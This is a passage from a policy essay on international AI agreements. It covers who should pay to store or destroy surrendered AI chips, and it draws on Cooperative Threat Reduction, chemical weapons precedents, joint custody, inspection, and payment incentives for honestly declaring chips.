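Such help was voluntary, and donors could hesitate. Arms Control Today's *Libya Chemical Weapons Destruction Costly* reported that when Libya gave up its chemical weapons, US defence officials were reluctant to spend their limited funds on destroying them. An AI agreement that relied on voluntary help could leave chips in a poor country's warehouse while richer members argued over who should pay.

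### Cooperative Threat Reduction: paying for a former rival

When the Soviet Union began to break up after a failed coup in August 1991, it had nuclear weapons in four of its republics. That November, the US Congress authorised $400 million of defence money to help destroy and safeguard Soviet weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* puts total spending by three US government departments at over $13 billion by 2012, including wider work such as border security and research grants for former weapons scientists.

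Supporters mainly argued that the spending was in the United States' own interest. Senators Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Joe Biden warned that weapons could be stolen, sold or used if the system guarding them collapsed. Biden described the spending as "assisting ourselves". Opponents saw it as foreign aid and wanted the money for the US military. Some also warned that it would free Russian money for new weapons.

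The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads and eliminate more than 1,400 long-range missiles. The Clinton administration also credited the aid with giving Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a reason to surrender the nuclear weapons on their territory. The aid was probably only one reason among several, but it removed a practical obstacle for governments with little money.

Paying for a facility did not guarantee that the other country would use it as planned. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel. In 2002, Russia revealed that it had used the fuel in its space programme, leaving the plant with nothing to process. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that this and another failed project had cost almost $200 million. According to a summary published by the National Academies, the Defense Department's inspector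 general concluded that the contract should have included a Russian commitment to supply the fuel, inspection rights and remedies.

The United States also helped Russia build a store at Mayak for nuclear material from up to 25,000 warheads. Construction alone cost $387 million. The store began accepting material in July 2006, although the two countries had not agreed on how the United States could confirm that the material came from dismantled warheads.

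The same thing could happen with AI chips, which are at least as easy to repurpose as rocket fuel. A country could accept money for a destruction plant and then keep its best chips running. Donors could reduce this risk by paying for results. In Ukraine, for example, the United States bought empty missile casings only after Ukraine had removed the fuel at a plant it financed itself. Under an AI agreement, donors could pay for each chip after inspectors had witnessed its destruction.

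The objection that payments free up money for new weapons applies to AI too. A government that sold its old chips to an international fund could spend the proceeds on newer ones. The payment would then improve security only if inspectors also tracked new production and kept the new chips under control.

### The custody problem

A government that holds surrendered chips could use them to break the agreement. It might want to develop better weapons, or it might fear that its rival is already cheating. Keeping the chips at a few large sites makes them easier to inspect but also easier to seize.

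The chips could be useful quickly. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 connected H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about three hours. But the draft's limit is unusually strict. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher. The same chips would need about four months to reach that level, which would give other countries more time to respond.

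Early destruction solves the problem most completely, since nobody can seize a destroyed chip. But it delays rebuilding only briefly if factories keep making chips. At the 2025 rate of sales, manufacturers could replace 100,000 chips in about four days and the capacity of the entire stock in less than two years. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, but only if the agreement also dismantled the chip supply chain.

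Neither side would want to destroy its chips first. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by setting intermediate targets after three, five and seven years. The United States and China could destroy matching amounts in stages, and either could stop if the other fell behind. The stages would probably need to be much shorter for AI chips, because a chip can lose most of its value within a few years.

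**Joint custody** would keep the chips intact but prevent one government from removing them unnoticed. Guards from both sides could control the store together, using locks that need a key from each. The two governments could also keep the chips apart from the servers and network equipment needed for large-scale training. Putting the store somewhere with little electricity would be a simple further safeguard. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 100 megawatts, so a government would have to move the chips or build a large power connection before it could use them.

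Foreign guards could not stop the host country's army, but they could make a seizure obvious. Storing the chips in a neutral country would keep them from both rivals, though the neutral country might then want to use them itself. An international body would face the same difficulty, because its store would have to be on some country's territory.

**Outside inspection** leaves a government or company in charge of the chips and lets others check them. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles is a strong precedent. It allowed inspectors to monitor certain former missile sites for thirteen years, and they could weigh large vehicles leaving the sites and X-ray some of them. At a chip store, inspectors could check outgoing vehicles and also count the chips in the store.

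*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. Its rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. But an earlier nuclear system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspection can therefore protect chips in a known store fairly well, but it offers much less assurance about chips that a country never declared.

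Leaving chips with private owners under inspection could also give some warning. A government would have to take control of the company's data centre before it could use the chips, and inspectors would probably notice. This protection is weaker where the state already controls the company.

### The case for keeping the chips

A government that had destroyed its chips would have to wait for new ones if the halt ended early or the agreement collapsed, possibly while a rival used a hidden stockpile.

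Working chips also have civilian uses, such as running existing AI models. Destroying chips that inspectors can monitor reliably would give up these uses for little gain in security. Scher and Thiergart discuss designing chips that run AI models efficiently but are poor at training them. They warn that people could probably adapt today's specialised chips for training, so manufacturers would have to design new ones.

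The parties could also build the agreement's rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could block the training of a large model unless it passed safety checks. A country that left the agreement would have to make new chips without these restrictions, which would give others time to react. This favours keeping the surrendered chips that engineers can retrofit and destroying the rest.

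Avoiding the cost of replacement is a good reason to store chips for a few years, but not for decades. At $15,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $1.5 billion. If the price of computing power falls by 30 percent a year, the same capacity will cost about $250 million after five years, far more than the $49 million cost of storage in the earlier example. After ten years, it will cost only about $42 million, while storage will have cost about $95 million. Buying new chips would then be cheaper, even after adding $20 million for destroying the old ones.

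This calculation depends on technical progress continuing. If the agreement held back chip design and production, old chips would keep more of their value, and storing them for longer could make sense. But their military value would also last longer, so the custody problem would remain.

I would destroy chips that are broken, obsolete or impossible to monitor, and keep newer ones only where other countries can verify that nobody is using them.

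### How the choice of payer affects honesty

Most chips would come under an agreement because their owners declared them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They note that if inspectors track all new chips, finding hidden ones is mainly a problem at the start. The payment rules therefore matter most when owners first decide what to declare.

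Suppose that a hidden chip is worth *V* to its owner, and inspectors find a share *d* of hidden chips and confiscate them. If an owner receives a net payment of *N* for declaring a chip, honesty pays when

fine > ((1 − *d*) × *V* − *N*) / *d*

The table assumes that a chip is worth $15,000 and that inspectors find half of all hidden chips. The custody charge is the earlier 30-year figure of about $3,700 per chip.

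| Payment rule | Owner's net payment per chip | Fine needed per hidden chip |
|---|---|---|
| Owner pays for custody, no compensation | −$3,700 | More than $22,400 |
| State pays for custody, no compensation | $0 | More than $15,000 |
| Owner receives compensation but pays for custody | $11,300 | None |
| Owner receives compensation and state pays for custody | $15,000 | None |

Compensation affects owners' honesty more than the custody charge does, but it may not be enough if a ban makes chips scarce. If a hidden chip were worth $200,000, an owner offered $15,000 to surrender it would still need to face a fine of more than $170,000 to have a financial reason to do so.

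An **owner-pays** rule follows the polluter-pays principle and spares taxpayers who never profited from the chips. It also encourages owners to destroy chips rather than store them for a long time, if governments allow it. But the principle fits chips less well than nuclear waste, because nuclear operators knew from the beginning that their plants would leave waste behind, while chip owners bought a legal product that governments later restricted. Without compensation, the rule also gives owners the strongest reason to hide chips, especially old ones worth less than the charge.

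**If the state pays**, the cost falls on the government that decides how long to store the chips and how to destroy them. Owners face no financial penalty for declaring their chips, and the state can pay even if the company fails. But the state may delay, as the United States did with spent nuclear fuel. Generous compensation can also attract false claims. Owners might import old chips or repair scrap to sell to the government, so the state should pay only for chips that were in the country before a cut-off date.

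The case for **shared funding** is that every member benefits when dangerous hardware is under control. Sharing the cost could also persuade poorer countries to declare chips they cannot afford to guard. Buying a million chips at $15,000 each would cost $15 billion, slightly more than the United States spent on threat reduction over two decades.

If countries pay according to how many chips they declare, each has a reason to declare fewer. Basing contributions on the size of each country's economy avoids this, but it lets a country keep chips in storage at other members' expense, unless a government that blocks destruction has to pay for the extra years of storage.

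Money will influence governments less than companies, because storage costs are trivial compared with a possible military advantage. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, whatever the payment rules. Only inspections, intelligence and credible penalties can address that suspicion.

Even an honest government may miss some chips in its first count. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to report, secure and destroy any weapons they discover after their initial declaration. An AI agreement could add a period in which countries and companies may correct their declarations without a fine, followed by much higher penalties for undeclared chips that inspectors find.
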